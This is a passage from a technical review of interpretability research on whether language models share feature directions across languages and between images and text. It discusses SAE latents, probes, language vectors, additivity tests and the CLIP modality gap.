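A percentage from one layer therefore can't describe a whole model, and sharing directions probably saves the most capacity in the middle layers, if it saves any. But the scores for those layers come from the weakest of the three tests. They measure where latents fire, while the interventions changed the language-specific latents, not the shared ones.

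### Latents compared with single neurons

Andrylie and colleagues studied which latents and which neurons respond to one language, and what suppressing them does. Their method for latents, SAE-LAPE, adapts an earlier measure for neurons. For each of 15 languages, they find the share of tokens on which a latent is active, then rescale the 15 shares to add up to 1. The entropy of the rescaled shares is 0 if the latent is active in only one language and ln 15, about 2.7, if it is equally active in all of them.

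They then suppressed the latents or neurons specific to one language and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Suppressing latents in Llama 3.2 1B mainly raised perplexity on the language they were specific to. Suppressing neurons had weaker effects that spread more to other languages.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the latents were also better than neurons at identifying the language of a text. Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's latents fired and chose the language with the highest count. This was almost as accurate as fastText, a standard tool, while the same method with neurons did poorly. In Google's Gemma 2, latents and neurons were about equally good.

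Part of the difference may come from how the two groups were chosen. The latent group excluded any latent that was at least half as active in a second language as in its main one. The neuron group was the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, which could include neurons shared by several languages. The selected latents were not perfectly specific either. One latent for Turkish also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and one for Japanese responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

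Andrylie and colleagues also tested shared latents. They found 503 that at least two languages shared, and suppressed those common to all 15. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose in every language, by between 10% (English and French) and 26% (Turkish and Bulgarian). This is consistent with shared directions, but some of the increase may come from disturbing the activations at all, rather than from losing information that the languages share. The method subtracts a fixed amount at every token, including tokens where the latent was not active, and adding the same amount instead also raised perplexity, by 12% to 34%.

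### Removing and editing grammatical features

Brinkmann and colleagues tested grammatical features, such as plural number and past tense, by removing and editing latents. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They took sentences in those 23 languages from a collection with grammatical labels on every word.

For each grammatical concept in each language, they trained a linear probe on activations from a middle layer of the model. They also trained an SAE at the same layer, mostly on English text. To find out which latents a probe relied on, they used attribution patching, which estimates how far the probe's output would move if only one latent changed. The estimate is the change in the latent's activation between two inputs, multiplied by the slope of the probe's output with respect to that latent. For each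 probe, they kept the 32 latents with the largest estimated effects.

Each language had its own probe, so the overlap between these lists is a form of separate estimation, although it compares latents rather than cosines. For some concepts, the overlap reached 50% of the combined list, or about 21 shared latents for two lists of 32. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The two models gave similar results, so this kind of sharing does not seem to require training on a balanced mix of languages.

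Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every multilingual latent, meaning any on the lists for at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Because this definition includes latents shared only by Spanish and Portuguese, they repeated the test, removing only the most multilingual quarter of the latents. Performance still fell to 64%, so the probes relied mostly on a fairly small group of widely shared latents.

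This is the best evidence here against spare copies for each language, but it concerns the probes, not the model's own predictions. The lists contain the latents that mattered most to the probes, so removing them was bound to hurt the probes' performance somewhat. A probe trained before the removal can also fail even if the activations still contain a language-specific copy that a new probe could be trained to detect.

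Some latents also belonged to more than one grammatical feature. On average, two features shared 13.9% of their multilingual latents, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Many languages mark gender and number with a single word ending, which may explain the larger overlap.

The translation experiments come closer to testing the model itself. Brinkmann and colleagues chose one multilingual latent each for tense, number and gender. They set the latent to a multiple of its highest normal activation while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They used 64 examples for each setting and left out gender for Turkish, which does not mark it. They scored each translation by giving it back to the unedited model and checking whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past tense.

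Changing a single latent often changed the intended grammatical feature of the translation and rarely changed the others, but for some concepts one latent was often not enough. Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength of the edit for each concept and language, and some edits produced degenerate text. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output. The edits show that a model can use the same direction for a grammatical feature in several languages, but not that the direction works equally well in each language or is the only one the model uses for that feature.

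### Shared attention heads

A model saves parameters only if its languages share computation as well as directions. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for shared computation in subject-verb agreement, the rule that changes "I speak" to "he speaks". They studied 29 languages in six models and examined the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one token to another.

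Each prompt contained a verb and a pronoun in the language being tested, and the model had to supply the verb's ending. The researchers ran each prompt with the right pronoun and with a wrong one. They then reran the wrong-pronoun version, replacing one head's output with its output from the right-pronoun run. If this restored the right ending, the head was important for agreement. They did this for every head to map the heads' importance in each language, then calculated how strongly the maps for different languages correlated.

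Among languages that change the verb to fit the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which two grammatical persons the prompts compared. Correlations between individual pairs of languages varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. The maps for these languages had much less in common with those for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which did not change the verb in these tests.

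English changes the verb only in the third person singular. In all six models, the English maps were closer to those of the conjugating languages when the prompt required this change than when it did not. Sharing between two languages therefore seems to depend partly on whether they need the same grammatical operation.

A head has its own weights, so two languages that rely on the same head use some of the same parameters. But a head's output is a vector, and the languages could use different directions within it. Gidi and colleagues always replaced a head's output with its output from another prompt in the same language. Replacing a head's output on a German prompt with its output on a Spanish one would test for a shared direction more directly. They also found that heads important in two languages divided their attention similarly among the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt.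 But quite different heads could look alike when there are only three categories.

The study also covers only artificially formatted prompts that the model answered correctly, and it does not examine the MLPs. An average correlation of 0.59 is evidence of partial sharing, but it does not measure the fraction of parameters that the languages share.

### Similar geometry without interchangeable function

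The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026), which tested whether a latent's value in one language can replace its value in another without changing the model's predictions. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters attempted school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The analysis used only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

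Bogdanov and Huang trained two SAEs at each layer they studied: an ordinary SAE and one they call GI-SAE, which was also trained to make its latents respond similarly to the same problem in every language. To test the latents, they took two solutions to the same problem in different languages and found the latents that were active in both. They replaced these latents' values in one solution with the values from the other and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Dividing this change by the number of latents replaced gives the disruption per latent.

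They also measured the similarity of the languages' activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the same set of problems is arranged in two spaces. CKA ignores rotation, so if the Korean activations were a rotated copy of the English ones, CKA would be perfect even if no concept had the same direction in both languages. A high CKA is therefore weaker evidence for a shared direction than a high cosine.

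GI-SAE raised CKA at nearly every layer. However, it reduced the disruption per latent at only 39 of the 78 layers:

| Model | Active latents shared by two languages, ordinary SAE | Layers where GI-SAE reduced disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0 of 16 |

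Llama had the largest gains in CKA, but GI-SAE reduced disruption at fewer than half of Llama's layers. The extra training changed only the SAE, not the model. Researchers can therefore make languages look more alike by changing the SAE, without finding latents that are more interchangeable.

The Gemma results suggest that in ordinary SAEs too, a high rate of shared latents need not mean that languages share concepts. At layer 15, two languages had more than 96% of their active latents in common, but swapping the values changed the model's top prediction 63% of the time, partly because the swap replaced almost all the active latents at once. At layer 21, values from a different problem caused slightly less disruption per latent than values from the same problem, so the latents shared there seem to represent little about the particular problem.

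The models may still share directions despite these failures. Bogdanov and Huang matched positions by counting back from the end of each solution, and the same count can land on different words in different languages. A swap could then disrupt the model because the content differs, even if both languages use the same direction for the same content. In 12 of the 14 cases covered by control tests at seven layers, swaps between translations of the same problem were less disruptive than swaps between different problems.

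The results for some models also depend on whether the swaps are made on rescaled activations. The researchers trained the SAEs on rescaled activations but made the main swaps on the original scale. When they repeated the swaps on rescaled activations at six layers, the comparison between the two SAEs reversed at three, all in Llama or Phi, while both Qwen results held.

The latents that languages shared most consistently were mostly markers of the end of an answer, such as the final full stop, or of the word that introduces it, such as "is" in English and "ist" in German. Latents like these can raise the measured rate of sharing even if the languages share few directions for the mathematics itself.

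## Testing whether language identity has its own directions

A shared code needs a direction for each language as well as each concept, and each language's direction must be the same for every concept. If switching to French changed the representation of "dog" in one way and "cat" in another, the model would need extra directions for particular concepts in particular languages, and C + L directions would be too few.

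### Language vectors

Researchers usually estimate a language's vector by averaging. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, used FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into 200 languages. For each language ℓ, they averaged a layer's activations over every token of every sentence except the first token, which gave a vector vℓ. The sentences have the same content in every language, so the average over all languages, c, should represent the content. Subtracting it leaves the language vector:

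rℓ = vℓ − c.

One steering method adds a multiple of r(German) − r(French) to a model's activations to make it answer a French prompt in German. This steering reduced wrong-language replies in three models on benchmarks covering 18 languages, and largely preserved task performance.

The calculation produces a vector for each language whether or not language identity has its own directions. If the model had a separate direction for each concept in each language, the French vector would be the average of dog-in-French, cat-in-French and every other French direction, minus the overall average. The steering result is more informative, because adding the German vector in such a model would strengthen all German concepts equally, so it would not turn dog-in-French into dog-in-German.

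The idea that languages share a common space, with a different offset for each language, owes much to Chang, Tu and Bergen's *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022). They studied XLM-R, a model that fills in missing words in 100 languages. For each of 88 languages, they found the mean activation and the directions in which activations varied most around it. For the median language, these directions spanned 335 of the layer's 768 dimensions.

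When Chang and colleagues projected a language's activations onto its own subspace, discarding everything outside it, perplexity rose only slightly. Using another language's subspace raised perplexity a great deal, but in the middle layers most of this increase disappeared when they moved that subspace to the first language's mean. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between the centred subspaces was no larger than a five-degree rotation would produce. When they shifted activations from one language's mean to another's and projected them onto the second language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the second language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%.

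A shared subspace, like a high CKA, does not show that each concept has the same direction in both languages. Chang and colleagues did find that nouns, verbs and adjectives separated along the same axes in every language, but they did not compare individual concepts. Their text also came from the web, not from translations, so the difference between two languages' means could partly reflect different topics.

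### The additivity test

If language is a separate vector added to the concept, the difference between English and French must be the same for every concept. Consider a space with one axis for "dog", one for "cat" and one for language, where English is 1 and French is −1:

| Input | Original axes | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| dog-English | (1, 0, 1) | (1.41, 0, 0) |
| dog-French | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1.41) |
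| cat-English | (0, 1, 1) | (0.71, 1, 0.71) |
| cat-French | (0, 1, −1) | (−0.71, 1, −0.71) |

The English inputs have a mean of (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the overall mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the procedure of Sterz and colleagues gives (0, 0, 1) as the English vector. Dog-English minus dog-French is (0, 0, 2), and so is cat-English minus cat-French. If these two differences were unequal, there would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of the language depends on the concept.

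The last column shows the same four inputs after a rotation of the first and third axes by 45 degrees. Suppose each coordinate is now a neuron's activation relative to its resting level. The "dog" direction becomes (0.71, 0, −0.71) and the language direction becomes (0.71, 0, 0.71). They are still perpendicular, but the first neuron contributes to both. Its value is 1.41 for dog-English, 0 for dog-French and 0.71 for cat-English. A researcher who looked only at its strongest responses could mistake it for a detector of dogs in English text. The additivity test is unaffected, because the English–French difference is (1.41, 0, 1.41) for both dog and cat.

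Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, applied this test to 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. The model was a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model, and the test used the part that reads the input, called the encoder. Each embedding is the sum of an overall mean, a vector for the concept, a vector for the language and whatever is left over:

e = mean + concept + language + interaction.

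The test includes every concept in every language, so the total variance splits exactly into three shares. The last row below gives the shares for a hypothetical separate code in which all 13,635 concept-language combinations have perpendicular directions of equal length.

| Input | Concept | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Words inside an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |
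| Separate code (calculated) | 0.7% | 1.0% | 98.3% |

A perfect shared code would have no interaction. NLLB-200 is much closer to that than to the separate code, but interaction still accounts for nearly a third of the variance. Some of it must be noise, because there is only one embedding for each combination, and an inaccurate translation or an ambiguous English word such as "bark" counts as interaction. But some of it is systematic, because the leftover vectors for related concepts within a language tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.17, compared with about 0 for unrelated concepts. Each language therefore seems to shift groups of related concepts in its own way.

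For single words, ten dimensions account for two-thirds of the variance among the 135 language vectors, so the vectors must overlap. They also overlap in the construction that fits L languages into about log L extra dimensions.

NLLB-200 may be an unusually favourable case. A translation model has to represent many languages in a form that one decoder can use, and its input includes a language tag, which could account for part of the constant shift. The share for language also fell from 25.7% to 3.8% when Mathewson put the foreign word into an English sentence, so most of the "language" part of a word's embedding depends on the word's context.

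### Changing the language and keeping the content

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) describes the shared code as the sum of a concept part and a language part in perpendicular subspaces, so that either can change without the other. The paper tests this in Llama-2 by copying the last token's activation at one layer from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt for "book" in Italian into a prompt for "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layer 11 or earlier left the output as the Chinese word for lemon. Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed it to the Italian word for lemon, and copying at layer 17 or later changed it to the Italian word for book.

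In the middle range, the copied activation changed the language but not the concept. This could happen without separate directions if the concept had not reached the last token by layer 16, because the copied vector would then have no concept to transfer.

A finer version of the experiment appears in Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They then changed the last token's activation in the failing prompt, one layer at a time, in four ways:

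- replacing it with the activation from the successful prompt for the same passage
- replacing it with the activation from a successful prompt for a different passage
- replacing it with the average activation over all the successful prompts
- keeping it and adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts.

At layer 16 of Gemma 3 4B, all four changes switched most outputs to English. They raised the match with the correct English translation by 28.5, 28.5, 31.8 and 29.4 points, on a scale that measures overlapping characters and words. The choice of passage made no measurable difference, and adding one fixed vector worked as well as copying the right activation. The choice of passage also had no significant effect at the equivalent layer of Qwen3.5 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B it had a small effect of 0.7 points out of about 47.

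The passage's content began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. On a four-choice reading test, copying Gemma's activation from the same passage raised accuracy to 71%, while copying it from a different passage left accuracy at 26%, near chance.

This is strong causal evidence that a single vector can switch a model to English regardless of the passage. But the switch happens just before the content reaches the token, so the experiment does not show language and content added together in one activation. The vector also concerns the output language, which may have a different direction from the input language.

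The 50 most relevant SAE latents captured only about half of this vector's variance at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13. When Qian and Scherrer changed only the latents that were clearly associated with the two languages, the outputs stayed in the original language. Counts of language-specific latents, such as the 226 that Cohere Labs found in Tiny Aya, could therefore miss a language direction that is spread over many latents.

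### Language-neutral layers that still identify the language

Many papers describe the middle layers of multilingual models as language-neutral, while others report that the language can be identified from the activations of any layer. Both can be right, because a model can represent "dog" with the same direction in English and French and represent the language with another direction.

Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B represents translations similarly but still encodes which language a sentence is in. Translations of the same sentence had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in that layer, compared with 0.59 in the first and 0.38 in the last. A linear probe identified the language of FLORES-200 sentences from the middle layer with a score of 92 out of 100. A method that guessed the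 language from a sentence's nearest neighbours scored only 55 there, down from 84 in the first layer.

Making the language axis ten times shorter in the example with dogs and cats reproduces this pattern. Dog-English is then (1, 0, 0.1) and dog-French is (1, 0, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The nearest neighbour of dog-English is now dog-French, at a distance of 0.2, while cat-English is 1.41 away. Guessing the language from the nearest neighbour would always fail, but a linear probe would always succeed because it can ignore the first two coordinates and check whether the third is positive.

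Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, argue that language identity is present throughout a multilingual model. They trained a linear classifier on each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to distinguish about 200 languages. The classifiers' average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. They also measured how far each of 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French was from the average for each language. In the first, eighth and last layers, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language.

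Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor organising the activations in every layer, though they do not rule out shared concepts. Closeness to the language average is weak support for language being the main factor, because nearly every sentence can be closer to its own language's average even when language accounts for only a small part of the activation. For example, even with the shortened axis, dog-English is slightly closer to the English average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.1), than to the French one, (0.5, 0.5, −0.1).

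In a strict shared code, the language vectors would contain all the information about language, so removing them would make the language impossible to identify. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using mathematics problems in 11 languages. The averages for the 11 languages can differ along at most ten directions, which they removed from four models. A linear probe trained after the removal still identified the language of unseen problems more than 99.7% of the time.

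A probe trained before the removal did far worse in three of the models, falling to between 24% and 36% at the layers compared. The information was still there, and it could also have been there when Brinkmann and colleagues' probes failed.

A good deal of the language information was left, though a probe might need only a trace of it to succeed. In the middle layers, where the ten directions captured least, they accounted for only 24% to 45% of the squared length of the differences between translations. Punglia and colleagues used a method based on individual problems instead of averages, but it did little better with ten directions. With 100 directions, it captured 74% at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, on a different set of problems.

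Part of the remainder may not come from language itself, because translation also changes the wording and tokenization. The researchers also estimated the ten directions on different problems from the ones they tested, so the directions they removed may have been slightly wrong. Even so, one constant vector per language does not describe these models well. Language probably has more than L directions, though the number could still be tiny compared with the millions of directions in a separate code.

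### Related languages

The evidence is against the model treating each language as an unrelated label. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language is a causally separable variable, meaning one that could change without affecting other properties of the text. The tests covered four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models.

For each of the 28 pairs of languages, they collected words and their translations and averaged the differences between the words' output vectors. A model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's output vector. The researchers then compared the 28 directions using a modified dot product,

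⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b,

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This reduces the weight of directions in which all words vary a great deal. If two properties are separable, their directions should be nearly perpendicular by this measure.

Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly perpendicular, but the exceptions reflected relationships between the languages. For example, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text. In each family, the four languages formed the corners of a rough tetrahedron, which was approximately perpendicular to a direction for the family. The models therefore seem to represent the family and the particular language separately.

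Nearly perpendicular directions are common in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so the pattern of overlaps is more informative than the lack of overlap elsewhere. The 28 directions are also not 28 separate features. If each were exactly the difference between two of eight language vectors, all 28 would fit in seven dimensions. The test compared languages mainly with each other, adding only three other properties, such as male versus female, so it provides little evidence about whether language is separable from most concepts. When Marinov and colleagues added the directions to activations, the scores of individual words shifted as expected, but this gave them limited control over the text the models generated.

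Qian and Scherrer had similar difficulty with closely related languages. Copying the last token's activation switched most outputs when the target was English, but at most 12% between Swedish and Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian, and at most 8% between Russian and Ukrainian. Yet SAE latents captured more than 90% of the direction that separated each pair. The last token therefore encoded the distinction but didn't control the choice of language, which may depend on other tokens or on several layers at once.

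When the directions for related languages overlap, Portuguese text also partly activates the Spanish direction. This interference is tolerable if the model only needs to identify the language with the strongest activation. It does more harm when a text mixes the two languages, or when a researcher tries to steer the model towards only one of them.

### Script, tokenisation and topic

Texts in different languages also differ in script, tokenization or subject, so a direction that separates Thai from English could represent the Thai alphabet rather than the language. In Martins and Dunn's classifier results, Thai scored almost 1.00 at every layer, and it was the only language in the data written in Thai script. Hindi scored about 0.76 because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

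Parallel texts control for topic but not for script or tokenisation. Mathewson controlled for script by comparing only languages with different writing systems. Subtracting the language averages made concepts stand out slightly more clearly in these pairs than in the full set of languages, whereas the alignment of concepts should have weakened if shared spelling explained it. Shared script doesn't explain why related languages have similar embeddings either. Among closely related languages with different scripts, those whose words sound more alike had more similar embeddings, with a correlation of 0.60.

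Comparing identical strings across two languages controls for both script and tokenisation. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). They put a sentence in one of the two languages before each string, then averaged the activations of the ambiguous string alone. These averages moved towards the language of the preceding sentence.

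However, a French sentence moved the strings furthest, even though none of the strings could be French. The direction therefore at least partly represents the language of the surrounding text. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that context matters. In six models, they tried to identify which of five languages a sentence was in from its last token. Accuracy was at chance, about 20%, before the first layer and between 93% and 99.8% after it. The last token is often only a punctuation mark, so the first layer probably adds information about the language from earlier tokens.

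The choice of probe can also change the answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied two kinds of probe to the same activations, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. One compared each activation with the clusters that different languages form. The other, the logit lens, applied the model's output layer to the activation early and checked the language of the resulting words. The clusters showed languages mixing in earlier layers and a smaller role for English, while the logit lens showed sharper distinctions between languages and much more English. An activation can lie among the French examples even when the output layer scores an English word highest, so "the language of a layer" can mean the language of the input or the language of the words the model is closest to producing.

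## Testing whether images and text share a direction

To share a code, images and text, like different languages, must use the same direction for each concept, and the difference between their representations must be the same for every concept. The best-known evidence concerns single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, that respond to a person or thing in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. One responds to pictures of spiders, to an image of the word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man.

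*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) points out that these neurons are in CLIP's image encoder. This encoder receives the word "spider" as a picture of letters, while captions go through a separate text encoder. The Spider-Man neuron therefore responds to different kinds of picture, and is not evidence about how CLIP represents captions.

Even a neuron that responded to both images and captions would be weaker evidence of feature sharing than a shared direction. Suppose a layer represents spiders in photographs along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and spiders in captions along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first neuron responds equally to both, but the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.36. A later layer that reads the photograph direction would receive a value of 1 from a photograph of a spider and 0.36 from a caption about one.

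### The modality gap

CLIP's two encoders each produce an embedding of length 1 in the same space. Contrastive training raises the dot product between an image and its own caption relative to the image's dot products with other captions. Images and captions still occupy separate regions of the space, which researchers call the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports that the centres of CLIP's two regions are 0.82 apart, while the maximum possible distance between two embeddings is 2.

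Image and text embeddings can share concept directions even if there is a gap between them. Suppose we add the same vector g to every caption embedding, ignoring the rescaling to length 1. The dot product of an image embedding x with each caption embedding then changes by the same amount, x · g, so the ranking of captions for that image stays the same. The ranking of images for a given caption also stays the same if g is perpendicular to the differences between image embeddings.

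Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, explain why training leaves such a gap. In a CLIP model with random starting weights and 512 dimensions, they found that 25 dimensions contained 99% of the variance among image embeddings, and 230 contained 99% of the variance among captions. In at least 257 dimensions, neither kind of embedding varies much, but images and captions start from different constant values. The gradient for the embedding of image i is

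λ Σ αⱼ(tⱼ − tᵢ), summed over the captions j,

where tᵢ is the embedding of the image's own caption, αⱼ depends on how well caption j matches image i, and λ is a constant. Only differences between captions appear in the formula, so anything that all captions have in common cancels out. Training therefore does not push images towards captions along the constant dimensions. In a simulation with 1,000 artificial pairs, the gap in those dimensions shrank only from 0.99 to 0.82.

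Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured the gap between image and caption embeddings in 23 combinations of model and dataset. The direction along which the whole set of embeddings varies most accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average caption, and it separated images from captions perfectly. Modality therefore has a strong identity direction. But two averages always differ by a single vector, even if images and text use separate codes, so the averages can't show whether the difference is the same for every concept.

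### Latents that fire for one modality

SAEs trained on these embeddings seem at first to find separate latents for images and text. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings of photographs and captions from four models, including CLIP and Google's SigLIP. For each latent, they calculated the share of its activity that came from images. This share was close to 0 or 1 for most latents, and these single-modality latents accounted for almost all of the activity.

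But many of these latents formed pairs that linked images to text. Papadimitriou and colleagues scored each pair by how strongly the two latents fired together on an image and its caption, multiplied by the cosine between their directions. For example, a latent for pictures of surfboards was strongly linked to a cluster of text latents for related descriptions.

Many latents also had directions that barely distinguished images from captions, although the latents fired for only one or the other. The SAE's threshold can produce this result. Suppose the "dog" direction gives a reading of 0.30 on pictures of dogs and 0.20 on captions about dogs. If the SAE keeps only readings above 0.25, the latent fires only for the pictures, even though the captions contain the same direction.

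An ordinary SAE can therefore hide sharing that exists. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by adding a small reward to the SAE's training when an image and its caption activate the same latents. They reasoned that a concept shared by images and text should have the same average squared activation in both.

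The first test of the method used artificial data with known features. When images and text used identical directions for shared concepts, the ordinary SAE scored 0.29 for matching the true pattern of activity, and the aligned SAE scored 0.52. When the directions differed, both scored about 0.82, so the reward did not seem to create shared latents where none existed.

Dhimoïla and colleagues then applied the method to six CLIP-type models. Most latents now fired for both images and text, while a few very active ones fired for only one. They conclude that the shared latents carry all the alignment between images and captions, and that the single-modality latents explain the modality gap.

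The claim that shared latents carry all of the alignment is too strong for some of the models. By the researchers' measure, shared latents accounted for about 16 times as much alignment as single-modality latents in two of the models, but only 1.5 times as much in SigLIP2. Removing the single-modality latents gave better evidence for the claim. The gap almost disappeared, and the measured loss in retrieval was at most 0.021 in five models, though it was 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model.

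Moving the average image embedding and the average caption embedding to the same point left the two sets of embeddings clearly separate, so images and captions differ by more than one constant vector. Part of the remaining difference is information that only one modality has, such as a photograph's cropping, which would not be evidence against a shared direction for "dog".

### Estimating the directions separately

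A latent that fires for both images and text has only one direction, so it can't show whether the model uses two slightly different ones. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues avoided this problem by training one SAE on images and another on captions. They used four models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2) and gave each SAE 8,192 latents, eight of which could be active at a time.

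To find latents for the same concept, they ran both SAEs on matched images and captions and calculated how strongly each image latent's activity correlated with each text latent's. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two latents' directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

Pairs with a higher correlation tended to be closer together, but even those with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not cluster near zero distance. The two latents for "baseball" were 0.42 apart, and the two for "policeman" were 0.50 apart. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

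Errors in estimating the directions could account for some of this distance, since two SAEs trained on the same data also learn different directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and paired up their latents. The average cosine was only 0.16 over all latents, but 0.92 over the 512 most active. Retraining alone would therefore produce a distance of about 0.08 for frequent concepts, much less than 0.42, but it could produce all of the distance for rare ones. The paired latents may also differ slightly in meaning. The activity of the "baseball" latents had a correlation of 0.67, so one might respond to the players in a picture and the other to the name of the sport.

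Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training aligns common concepts better than rare ones. Each concept contributes to the similarity of matched pairs in proportion to its average squared activation, so aligning a common concept raises that similarity more than aligning a rare one.

### How the size of an SAE affects apparent sharing

Lee and colleagues also proved that the number of latents affects whether an SAE finds shared or separate directions. Suppose a model has n concepts, each with one direction for images and a different one for text. When features are very sparse, an SAE with at least 2n latents reconstructs the embeddings best by giving each direction its own latent. Every concept then has two latents, even if its two directions are quite similar.

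With fewer than 2n latents, some directions have to share a latent. If all features are about equally strong, the SAE tends to merge directions that are close together, and the merged latent points in the best compromise direction. The merged directions may belong to one concept in two modalities or to two different concepts. A latent that fires for both pictures and captions of dogs can therefore result from the SAE's limited size.

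Merging also happened in an SAE that had more than enough latents. In one experiment with artificial embeddings, an SAE with 8,192 latents for 3,072 directions still merged image and text directions that were close but not identical. The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training does not always find.

The reward that Dhimoïla and colleagues used can also force the SAE to merge two directions if it is strong enough. Lee and colleagues showed that, for a single concept whose two directions have cosine ρ, the SAE merges them once the reward's weight exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For "baseball", with a cosine of 0.58, the threshold is 0.53. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001, which makes forced merging seem unlikely, although the two papers scale their losses differently.

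Separate directions were more useful when Lee and colleagues tested retrieval on CLIP. They represented images and captions by their active latents and measured how often the right caption ranked first for an image. An SAE trained on both modalities ranked it first for 6.1% of images, or 4.7% with the reward added, a difference within the variation between runs. Two separate SAEs, with latents matched afterwards by correlation, reached 16.0%. This supports estimating the directions separately, but the SAE trained on both modalities also divided its latents between them, so the test doesn't measure how far the model's own image and text directions differ.

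The two papers may be describing the same geometry. The image direction for "baseball" can be the sum of a part shared with text and a part specific to images. An SAE trained on images alone would represent the whole sum with one latent, while the aligned SAE could represent the two parts with separate latents.

### What a partly shared direction saves

Let φ be the image direction for "baseball" and ψ the text direction, both of length 1. Their cosine is 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. If s is the direction halfway between them and d is the direction of their difference, then

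φ = 0.89s + 0.46d and ψ = 0.89s − 0.46d.

Squaring the coefficients shows that 79% of each direction's squared length lies along the common direction s and 21% along the difference. A single merged latent would point along s and lose that 21%.

The capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives each of the two directions 1/(1 + 0.58²) = 0.75 of a dimension if we count only this pair:

| Image and text directions | Cosine | Capacity of the pair, in dimensions |
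|---|---|---|
| Identical, merged into one | 1 | 1 |
| "Baseball" | 0.58 | 1.50 |
| "Policeman" | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 2 |

By this measure, partial sharing saves half a dimension for "baseball", while full sharing would save one. The formula penalizes the overlap between φ and ψ, but in CLIP this overlap causes no interference because each embedding comes from either an image or a caption. The overlap allows the model to match images with captions.

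As in the additivity test for languages, the number of directions the model saves depends on whether d is the same for every concept. If it is, the model needs one direction per concept plus one for modality. If each concept has its own d, the model needs two directions per concept and loses much of the saving.

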